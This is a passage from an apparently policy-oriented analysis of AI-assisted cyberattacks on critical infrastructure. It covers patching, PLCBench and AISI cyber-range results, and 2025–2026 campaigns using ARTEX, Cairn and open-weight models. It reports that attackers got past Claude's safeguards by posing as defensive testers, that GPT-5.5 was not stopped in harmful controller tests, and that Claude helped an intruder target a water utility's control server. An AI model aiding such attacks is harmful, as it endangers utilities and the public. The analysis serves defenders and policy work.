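- *Every system can take the patch.* If a fifth of them never can, the middle row becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. In the top row the exposed share rises from 3% to about 23%, so even fast patching can't get rid of the problem.
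- *Patching goes on at a steady rate.* In practice the careful operators probably patch early and the rest trail behind, so the true share would fall quickly at first and then hardly at all.
- *Attackers can do nothing before the head start ends and can exploit the flaw everywhere afterwards.* Some attackers could exploit it earlier without the model, and others will never try.

An attacker can't necessarily reach a vulnerable system, which is the main reason an operator that patches slowly can still take useful precautions.

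### What operators can do without a patch

The quickest measure is to take control equipment off the internet. An attacker abroad can't exploit a flaw in a pump controller without a route to it. CISA and its partners recommended this in an advisory that Viakoo summarised in July, after attackers had targeted controllers in water, energy and government services. They also advised operators to turn the physical switch on each controller to its "run" position, which on many models stops anyone from loading a new program remotely. An engineer then has to visit the controller to change its program, which would require a lot of travel at a water company with one technician and twelve pumping stations.

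Where some connection has to remain, the usual approach is to separate the office network from the control network and send all remote access through one closely monitored machine. Operators can also set control computers to run only approved programs. IoT Worlds describes these measures as ways to reduce risk until patching is feasible, and points out that a security fix that halts production can do more harm than the flaw. The monitored machine probably runs Windows, so an attacker who gets an ordinary account on it could still use one of the kernel flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. But the technician can patch that machine every month without stopping a pump.

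Anthropic gave similar advice in May, recommending stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logging because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time. They also help against zero-days, which have no patch yet. An operator that patches slowly may therefore benefit more from a head start by using it to disconnect equipment than by trying to patch faster. Removing a forgotten modem takes an afternoon and still protects the operator when someone finds the next flaw.

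An operator has to know that a modem is there before it can patch it. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Dragos found that a lack of visibility into control networks causes more failures than zero-days do. Many operators noticed an intrusion only after it had affected their operations, and some could not interpret what they saw. The security firm Bridewell, quoted by ITPro, recommends that utilities first identify what they have on their office and control networks, then patch in order of operational risk.

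The last protection is being able to run the plant by hand. This doesn't prevent break-ins, but it can let staff working overtime keep water running that might otherwise be cut off for a week. It works only if people can still turn the valves by hand. A hospital's equivalent is paper records and a rehearsed plan for which operations to postpone. Backups of controller programs also help if someone has tested restoring one, because a technician can then reload the original program without knowing which flaw the attacker used.

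## What an attack on physical infrastructure needs besides a capable model

An exploit for Brightgate's gateway would get a gang into the water company's office network, but the pumps would keep running. The gang would still have to reach the control equipment, choose a command that harms this particular plant, and stop the safety systems and staff from reversing the damage.

Some people argue that lack of access to a capable model isn't what holds back attacks on infrastructure. This is true of the crudest attacks, which need so little skill that a better model hardly matters. It is less convincing for difficult attacks, because models have begun to supply labour and knowledge that used to take a specialist team months.

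### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Two attacks on Ukraine's grid, which the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence, show what each step involves.

In 2015, attackers got into regional electricity companies by emailing Office documents to staff, who opened them and allowed the small programs inside to run. Those programs installed malware called BlackEnergy.

The attackers then spent six months or more in the office networks, collecting passwords. Some of these passwords worked on the remote connection to the control network. That connection didn't require a second proof of identity, so the attackers could log in as if they were engineers.

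The attackers also had to learn how to turn off the power at three companies, each of which used different control software. On 23 December 2015 they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Their second attack, in December 2016, required deeper knowledge because malware known as Industroyer sent commands to a substation near Kyiv in the grid's communication protocols, without anyone using the operators' screens. Part of the city lost power for about an hour.

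In both the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers tried to stop the power companies from recovering. In 2015 they overwrote the software on devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. In 2016 the malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line before a fault can damage it. If this had worked, operators might have wrecked their own equipment by switching the power back on, but a programming mistake kept the malware's messages from reaching the relays.

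Neither attack is known to have needed a zero-day. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, patience and engineering knowledge, and the outages lasted hours. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that even states with massive resources spend years on attacks like these and often fail. So a model that is only good at finding unknown flaws probably wouldn't cause a wave of blackouts, but one that could do six months of an attacker's work in a few days might be more dangerous.

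### Two shortcuts

An attacker can skip the office network if a controller is connected directly to the internet. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a scan for controllers that still had the factory password, 1111, found at least 11 American targets, including a brewery and an aquatics centre as well as water utilities. Secure IoT Office reports that a US government advisory from April 2026 described Iranian-linked hackers reaching exposed Rockwell controllers at water and energy sites, again without a zero-day.

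This shortcut can also remove the need to understand the plant. Whoever attacked French supermarkets in October 2026 needed to know only that freezers must stay cold. A security engineer quoted in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* thought "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". Such exposed equipment is common. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* cites a count of nearly 5,000 refrigeration systems made by one manufacturer, Danfoss, that were still online in late October, weeks after the French attack.

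The damage from one exposed controller is usually local, though. The United States has about 170,000 separate drinking-water and wastewater systems with no national control room, so an attacker who finds the password to one town's pumps can control only those pumps. The Foundation for American Innovation regards this fragmentation as a source of resilience. The risk is greater where many sites use the same product with the same weakness, as the supermarkets did.

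The other shortcut is to disable the office systems without touching the equipment. In May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide used a leaked password for an old remote-access account to get into Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group encrypted office computers, including those used for billing. Colonial then shut down the pipeline, partly to keep the malware from spreading, and kept it closed for about five days. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

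A better model would help an attacker very little against a controller whose password is 1111. It could help a good deal with an attack like the one on Colonial, because that mostly requires moving through an office network, which is the skill The Last Ones measures.

### Crossing from the office to the control network

AISI's second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reports that the model failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the office part of the range, so the result didn't show whether it could attack control equipment. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also stalled in the office part.

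AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this as the first time any model had finished the range. This is some of the best evidence that access to a particular model can matter, because for a time the only model known to have carried out the whole simulated attack was one that Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. Since the office part had been the obstacle, earlier attempts seem to have lacked general hacking skill more than special knowledge of industrial equipment.

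An attack that succeeds three times in ten isn't reliable, and AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. The result also doesn't transfer easily to a particular water company, whose control network may have a different layout and may lack the flaws that AISI planted.

### Breaking into a controller

After the French attack, the OT security company Claroty tested how much AI could help someone break into a refrigeration controller. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* describes the test, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model on general sale, and a Danfoss AK-SM 800A in Claroty's laboratory. The researchers gave Claude the controller's software, which anyone can download, references to its known flaws, and some analysis tools. Claude correctly identified two flaws but then followed a wrong lead about how to get past the login. After the researchers redirected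 it and gave it a better tool for taking software apart, Claude combined two flaws to gain full control of the device. This took 28 minutes and about $6 of computing.

Claroty's researchers had a large advantage over most attackers because they had discovered these flaws themselves. Claroty's *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* explains that they had reported the flaws to Danfoss, which fixed them in a new version of the software. The test therefore measures how quickly an expert with AI can turn a published flaw into an exploit. It doesn't show that a novice could do the same, and it isn't evidence that the supermarket attackers used AI. Still, 28 minutes gives a store with an old controller very little time to install an update.

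Researchers at another security company, Forescout, gave Claude a harder problem: adapting an exploit they already had for one industrial controller to work on another. Daniel dos Santos, who leads the company's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude confirmed the flaw on the second controller and helped construct the exploit, but needed a researcher to tell it what to exploit and how. Once the researchers could run their own code on the controller, Claude took only minutes to write several working programs for attacking the network from it.

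The Forescout test gained access in an unusual way. Many controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network, so an attacker has to know which command to send but doesn't need an exploit.

### Choosing a command that does harm

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find out for themselves which protocol a controller used and which of its stored values controlled which pump or valve. The study used four real controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, and connected each in turn to four simulated processes, including a heater and a set of linked water tanks. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, live readings from it, and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds. The agent had up to 100 actions and one hour to achieve the goal.

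Five models each made three attempts at all 16 combinations, for a total of 240 runs.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 |
| Caused a disturbance lasting 5 seconds | 115 |
| Achieved the harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents failed mostly at two points. In 98 runs they couldn't read any data, usually because they couldn't find or use the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller's protocol. Almost every agent that could read the controller's values could also change them. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but couldn't keep the process in the harmful state because the controller kept correcting it. In the heater test, for example, the agent had to hold the temperature above 130°C, but a safety trip forced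 cooling above 135°C.

The agents were therefore held back by not knowing the process, but they often learned it by trial and error. In matched runs, the share of agents that achieved the goal after changing a relevant value rose from 44% to 64% when they had more detailed readings of the process. At the water company, an attacker might get such readings from the server that copies pump data to the office. Zhou and colleagues think obscure protocols and undocumented settings hinder attackers less and less, and advise operators not to rely on them for security.

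The choice of model matters once an attacker can reach a controller. GPT-5.5 achieved the goal in 79% of its runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31%, and the two open-weight models, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 19% and 10%. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 17%, but refusals counted as failures, so its score may understate its skill. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since April, though, and its safeguards evidently didn't stop it in these tests. The tests didn't include GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so open-weight models may since have caught up.

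Defenders can use the same ability. In January 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, announced an AI agent called ALOHA that reconstructs complex cyberattacks so that defenders can practise stopping them. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), ALOHA performs operations in minutes that used to take weeks. PNNL developed it with Anthropic, and the laboratory's researchers used Claude to stage attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that the researchers hope to make the tool open source eventually.

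PNNL's experts had a working simulation of the plant and knew which attacks they wanted to reproduce. An outsider attacking the water company has neither advantage, so we can't assume that a real attacker would save as much time as they did in the laboratory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and infrastructure security, similarly concludes that AI reduces the effort of moving from office systems to OT, but that an effective attack still depends on the protocols, the process, its safety constraints and the engineering of the particular site.

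### What the tests leave out

Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and *PLCBench* have no human defenders. *PLCBench* has automatic safety logic but no operator who might notice a tank's level rising, switch the pump to manual control and unplug the network cable. Ukraine's electricity companies recovered because people could take steps like these.

Leaving defenders out of a test range matters most for slow, noisy methods. An agent that tries hundreds of settings to learn what each one does would probably cause odd readings that defenders could notice long before it reached its goal. A patient human attacker observes the system first and changes few settings. But many small utilities have nobody monitoring their systems at night, so an undefended range may be a fair model of them.

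AISI is developing cyber ranges with active defences, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which one AI agent defends a network while another attacks it. A fair test of an infrastructure attack would need an active defender, a real physical process, and an attacker that starts outside the office network.

The tests also leave out physical damage. Keeping a simulated tank too full for 30 seconds doesn't show that an attack could flood a street. Real equipment may have a mechanical float valve or pressure relief valve that no command can override, and a serious attack would have to account for these.

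### Documented use of AI against control equipment

The clearest public case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files that investigators recovered from the campaign, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The unknown attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote a main attack program of 17,000 lines and kept revising it as parts failed.

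The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office systems to the control equipment, identified its purpose and classified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no interest in or knowledge of operational technology. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

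In this case, Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked, as people worried about AI and infrastructure had expected. But both companies' models were commercially available, and the intrusion ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so restricting that model could not have prevented it. A decent password was enough to protect the server. Dragos concludes that current models offer no new abilities specific to OT but make control equipment easier for intruders to notice. It also advises that prevention alone is no longer enough. That advice suits its business, since it sells monitoring for OT networks, but the Mexican case gives the advice some support.

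AI played a minor role in an attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025. The attackers entered more than 30 sites through remote-access gateways that didn't require a second proof of identity, according to IOActive's *Lessons from the Polish Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Part of one program they used to destroy data shows signs that an AI model wrote it. The logic in that part was backwards, which made the program slower than one that simply overwrote everything.

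At a heat and power plant, the attackers also faced a defence that the ranges lack. The plant had decoy files that no legitimate program should alter, and when the destructive program touched them, the security software stopped it. The attackers spent about 50 minutes rebuilding the program and trying again, but the same defence stopped it.

The most serious warning came in August 2026, when five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes attackers who find exposed Siemens controllers with internet scanning services, then use AI to write scripts for attacking them. The scripts use a free programming library for communicating with Siemens equipment, are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, and can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance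 and preparing to disrupt operations later, but didn't name the attackers or the AI models.

The agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools. The results in *PLCBench* make this plausible. One of the controllers under attack, the Siemens S7-300, was the easiest target in that test. All 60 runs against it read its data, and GPT-5.5 achieved the harmful goal in all 12 of its runs. The agencies' advice, which includes taking the controllers off the internet, is much the same as it would have been without AI.

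### Which attackers a restriction affects

All three cases involved AI already available to the attackers, and AI is not known to have caused a physical effect in any of them. It is therefore hard to argue that restricting Mythos Preview prevented a particular infrastructure attack. The restriction may still have delayed some attacks, though how useful a delay was would depend on the attacker.

A state that can spend six months inside an electricity company's computer network already has people who understand substations. A stronger model could let it prepare attacks on many more sites with the same staff, but it could probably attack even if one developer restricted access to its model.

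Criminal groups probably have the most to gain. They are experienced at breaking into office networks but often know little about control equipment, and they want to be paid quickly. A model that could break into an office network by itself would let a group run more attacks like the one on Colonial, and might find a way into OT that the group would otherwise have missed. But the Monterrey case shows how much help a group could already get from models on general sale.

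For low-skilled individuals, the most important factor is whether someone has left a controller exposed. If so, they need little help. If not, they would need a model that could carry out most of a long attack without supervision, so restricting such models makes a large difference to them in principle. Safeguards on public models also matter, since this group is the least able to get around them or to run a large open-weight model on its own hardware.

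The last column of the table is a judgement based on this evidence, since nobody has measured the effect directly.

| Attacker | What it can do without the restricted model | What the model would add | How much restricting it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Long, targeted attacks on a particular plant | Speed, and more targets per specialist | Little; it may slow preparation |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware in office networks; attacks on exposed controllers | More intrusions at once, and help finding a route into OT | Most, but only until they can get a comparable model |
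| Low-skilled individuals | Changing settings on exposed controllers with weak passwords | Long attacks that they could not carry out themselves | Almost nothing for exposed controllers; potentially a lot for well-separated ones |

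## What happened after a comparable open-weight model was released

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and about a month later a thief was using the model in attacks on South Korean banks. The months since the release are the first real test of two predictions. Lambert quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in April that "It would be chaos" if attackers had Mythos, but Lambert expected more of the familiar attacks and no collapse.

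By early December, 14 weeks after the release, attacks had risen sharply, and at least two large campaigns had used open-weight models. There was still no public case of an attacker using one to cut off power, water or hospital care.

### Attacks before the release

Attackers were already using AI, so GLM-5.3 can't be the cause of every attack since August. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reports that the group got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm, and that only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. In June 2026, a security consultant told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits used in real attacks weren't very good.

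Results improved over the summer, partly because of free software that directs a model through an attack. On 26 July, a Chinese engineer posted one such tool, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub for legitimate security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) explains how it works. The user names a target, and a model breaks the job into goals it can check. A "planner" agent chooses each step, "worker" agents carry it out with ordinary hacking tools, and another agent reports what worked.

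ARTEX is a system built around a model, and almost any model will work. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it. The developer stopped publishing the code after criminals began using it, but by late November researchers had counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX. AISLE had argued in April that the system around a model can matter more than the model, and attackers could now download such a system for free.

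### South Korean banks and more than 100 companies

The thefts from South Korean banks between late September and early October are the clearest public case of GLM-5.3 being used in a real attack. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program.

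The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) says at least nine banks were reported targets. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank on 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). CrowdStrike could identify the models only because the attacker had left folders of session records open on the internet.

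GLM-5.3 was only a supplement, though. The main model, V4.1 Flash, is poor at taking control of compiled programs but good at finding flaws in websites, which is closer to what this attacker needed. The attacker got into one bank through a loan inquiry service for brokers. The thefts show that criminals can profit from open-weight models, but they don't show that this attacker needed one as good as Mythos Preview.

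A second campaign began on 25 September and used Cairn, a free platform similar to ARTEX. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story, describes how Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, watched it through a Cairn server the hacker left exposed. The hacker wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left AI agents to do nearly everything else. The agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100, usually after about 23 hours each. Victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

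Fagerland estimated the cost at $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per site the agents tried. Zhuo and colleagues had warned that AI would make small targets worth attacking even if most attempts failed, and at $4 per attempt, that includes a small-town water company. But the agents broke into websites, and Deere and the appliance maker SharkNinja both said the damage was limited. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

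This hacker appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. Using Claude Code doesn't prove that a Claude model was involved, since the bank attacker had used it to run other companies' models.

### Freezers, a record update and a supplier

In October someone attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, notes that there has been much speculation that the attacker used AI, but no public confirmation. Claroty's laboratory test shows that AI could have helped, though the equipment was exposed enough that an attacker might not have needed AI.

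On 13 October Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, more than it fixed in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). The update was mostly the result of Microsoft searching its own code with MDASH, a system that combines several AI models with over a hundred specialised agents, though news reports often listed it among the month's disasters. Monthly counts in ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) show that the rise began in July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

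| Month (2026) | New flaws in Microsoft's update |
|---|---|
| April | 163 |
| May | 138 |
| June | 208 |
| July | 621 |
| August | 398 |
| September | 972 |
| October | 1,415 |

Attackers were already exploiting just one of the October flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) also reports that CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited flaws so far in 2026, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. The updates still create work for defenders, because companies have to test whether each one breaks other software.

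A more worrying attack involved ConnectWise, whose software IT contractors use to manage their customers' systems. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) lists energy among the industries targeted and reports that the group often gained high-level access to an organisation's cloud systems in under three hours.

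AI-driven speed didn't always help the group. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords, all of which failed. The attackers got in with stolen credentials that let their agents sign in as ConnectWise's own software. The security firm Huntress counted successful sign-ins at more than 300 customer organisations, and ConnectWise shut down its cloud backup service while it investigated. A small utility that hires a contractor to run its IT could lose control of its office accounts this way without having made a mistake. Microsoft did not say which model the group used.

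### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs around 70% of websites. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it stops and cleans up. If it was still building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who makes a request fail at exactly the right moment can use this to run commands on the server without logging in.

PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but hadn't seen it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). A researcher at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one." But in early August, researchers at the security company Calif built exploits with human expertise and AI tools from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that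 OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently. Wiz used two closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026).

The plan was to keep the flaws secret until everyone could patch at once, but information about them came out early, according to the timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers leaked, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. About eight hours after the video, scanning tools named after the flaws began to appear. Another company released software containing the fix more than six hours before the official patch, which came out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon later found somebody had tried an exploit on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, so at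 least one probable attacker knew about the flaws before the leak.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to consider disconnecting anything they could not fix immediately, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The UK government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. The Dutch government and London's Metropolitan Police also took websites down, and Australia's cyber agency shut the site that carried its advice.

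Three weeks later, the feared wave of break-ins had not happened. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* describes millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed successes, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. A working attack requires details of the target's memory that are hard to learn from outside, and most of the circulating exploits were unreliable. SC World's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Palo Alto Networks withdrew an early statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The number of attempts also overstates the hostile activity, since senders identified about a third of the traffic Fastly examined as defensive.

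Owners also patched unusually fast. The number of vulnerable PHP installations fell from about 45.7 million to 29 million, at roughly a million a day. At that rate, half would be fixed in just over three weeks, close to the pace of a well-run office network. It took warnings from several governments to get owners to patch this fast. The count is uncertain because many servers hide their version number.

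### Other attacks in October and November

By then people in the security industry were calling the month "Black October". *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) lists several attacks on governments. In Ukraine, hackers got into the apps that warn the public of danger and sent false alerts of nuclear attack. Thieves stole data from Denmark's population register, and Japan declared a cybersecurity emergency after a series of attacks on its companies. On 29 October someone stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and many people blamed a North Korean group.

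AI use is well established in only some of these cases. The head of a Japanese security firm offered an informed opinion, comparing the attacks in Japan to "carpet bombing" by AI that never tires, but didn't name a model. Thieves stole personal data on more than a million residents from a Texas utility, according to The Tribune's *Cybersecurity a challenge in the AI age*. There was no report of an interruption to the utility's service, or of how they got in.

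The attacks continued in November. Microsoft reported on 6 November that Storm-3358, a criminal group apparently based in Cambodia, was using ARTEX against financial firms, mainly in Southeast Asia. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* notes that Microsoft did not say how many break-ins succeeded. The European Commission shut down its staff system and a medical reimbursement app after an attack that used ARTEX. Attackers also stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, apparently with ARTEX among their tools, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*.

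On 25 November, Microsoft named six groups using ARTEX, including two from North Korea and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group best known for breaking into telephone companies. In early December, Canada warned of AI-assisted attacks and prepared to take some government websites offline. According to 444's *Annyi AI-alapú hackertámadás van, hogy Kanadában több állami honlapot is lekapcsolhatnak* (2026), Canada's cyber agency said that the flaws and techniques involved had long been known, but that AI let hackers find and exploit the flaws faster.

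### AI use and essential services, case by case

The last column of the table covers services such as power, water, healthcare, banking, food supply and public warnings. It excludes data theft.

| Event | Is AI use established? | Is the model known? | Was it open-weight? | Was an essential service interrupted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | Yes | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Mostly | None reported |
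| More than 100 companies | Yes | DeepSeek, version unnamed; possibly Claude | At least partly | No |
| French supermarkets | No | No | Unknown | Locally: freezers thawed |
| Microsoft's update | Yes, by defenders | Several models in MDASH | Unknown | No |
| ConnectWise | Yes | No | Unknown | Business backups only |
| PHP flaws | Yes, by defenders | Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, at Wiz | No | Government websites, mostly as a precaution |
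| Japanese companies | Widely reported | No | Unknown | None known |
| Ukrainian warning apps | No | No | Unknown | Yes: false alerts |
| Binance | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Texas utility | No | No | Unknown | None reported |
| Southeast Asian finance | Yes | No | Unknown | None reported |
| European Commission | Yes | No | Unknown | Staff systems only |
| US intelligence agencies | Apparently | No | Unknown | None reported |
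| Canadian government | Yes, according to Canada | No | Unknown | Possible precautionary shutdowns |

In the two cases where attackers directly disrupted an essential service, nobody has established that they used AI. Attackers known to have used AI mostly stole data or broke into accounts. American policy counts banks as critical infrastructure, so under that broad definition one could say that open-weight models have already contributed to attacks on it. But the record contains no case in which they contributed to a blackout, a water outage or a hospital closure.

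### How much attacks increased

*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026) has the best figures. It covers a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported large increases in October.

| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
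| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Seven firms in the table compared October with a year earlier, and the median change was a 41% rise, reported by Rapid7. That is large but far from catastrophic, and Rapid7 said the number of severe incidents had stayed level. Its vice-president said the climb had lasted all year, so GLM-5.3 can't have started it.

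These firms sell help with break-ins, and the PHP scare probably prompted some calls from companies that turned out to be safe. But their counts may miss victims, because some firms ran out of staff. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. One American company that Sygnia could not take on agreed to pay a ransom, and the gang replied that it was too busy and would be back when it had capacity.

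### Turbulence or rising danger

Lambert's prediction of an acceleration has held up better than the predictions of chaos. Most of the attacks were familiar ones carried out faster and against more targets, which is roughly what he meant. At the end of October he took reports of overworked security staff as evidence that the system was working. That is harder to accept after the Reuters survey, which showed that the system had reached its limit and was turning victims away.

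He had also checked too early. CrowdStrike published its report on the South Korean banks on 7 October, the day after his original post. By then, Cairn agents had been breaking into company websites for over a week. Neither campaign brought down public infrastructure, so his main claim still holds, but the lack of news coverage that month did not mean there had been no attacks.

The Center for AI Safety sees the same events as a sign of growing danger. It argues that the rise in incidents has closely followed the rise in AI hacking skill, and that AI lets less skilled people attack many targets at once. The Cairn campaign is good evidence for this. The Center's other evidence is more mixed. It cites Microsoft's record update and Google's finding that the monthly rate of disclosed flaws had doubled in 2026, but a disclosed flaw is often one that a defender has just fixed.

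Most of the disagreement is about the future. The center fears that if defences don't adapt, there could be a period in which everyone knows about serious flaws but nobody can patch them fast enough. Lambert thinks people will cope, if imperfectly. The PHP emergency supports his view for websites, because tens of millions of servers needed a fix and their owners installed it quickly. Pump controllers would be a much harder test of that view. According to Wilson, the NCSC thinks it highly likely that hackers will use AI to attack critical infrastructure faster and on a larger scale within two years.

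### What the autumn says about the delay

If Mythos Preview had been on general release in April 2026, an attacker would have faced software that Glasswing partners hadn't yet fixed. But ARTEX didn't exist until July, so the attacker would have had to build something similar first, perhaps with the model's help. The events of the autumn can't show whether the unfixed software or the lack of ARTEX would have mattered more.

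Much of the harm that autumn didn't depend on the flaws that a head start helps defenders fix. The ConnectWise attackers signed in with stolen credentials. Other groups used ARTEX to search public code for passwords programmers had left there by mistake. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, quoted by Wilson, said AI had produced no new attack paths or exploits. More months of patching would have done little against such attacks, though delaying capable models might still have slowed them by leaving attackers with less capable agents.

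The PHP incident is the strongest example in favour of giving defenders early access. Researchers with AI tools from a defenders' programme found a way to exploit an old flaw that people had thought too hard to use, and the maintainers released a fix before mass attacks began. If criminals had built a reliable exploit first, they could have used it on millions of unpatched servers. But the fix came out 54 days after GLM-5.3's weights, so the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 had already closed. Defenders kept their lead because they had started looking and the exploit was difficult. The models that Wiz names were also on general sale, which supports the critics' argument for broad access at least as well as it supports limiting access to a small group of partners.

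Attackers also use closed models, which makes the effect of the GLM-5.3 release harder to isolate. In August, Russian-speaking extortionists used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an ARTEX campaign in which attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to hunt for more keys. A gang that can steal access to hosted models has less need to download one. Even the DeepSeek user behind the Cairn campaign may have paid a hosting company, which could in principle have closed the account.

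The use of open-weight models in attacks probably goes unrecorded more often than the use of closed ones. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign, but no developer can monitor a model running on a private machine. CrowdStrike and Fagerland got their findings because careless attackers left their servers open. Many victims also don't disclose attacks, and most of the companies in the Cairn data didn't reply to Reuters.

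Serious attacks may also take longer than 14 weeks. Criminals had ARTEX from late July, but the surge in intrusions came in October. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 took six months to prepare. Intruders who got into an electricity company on 28 August 2026 and took as long would not be ready until the end of February 2027.

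## Whether controlled release can deter attackers

Controlled release probably discourages few people from attacking infrastructure. It can make some attacks harder for a few months, and a closed service's records can help identify people who misuse it. But an attacker can avoid both problems by waiting for a comparable open-weight model. The states most capable of causing a blackout seem to hold back mainly for political reasons, which a developer's release policy hardly affects.

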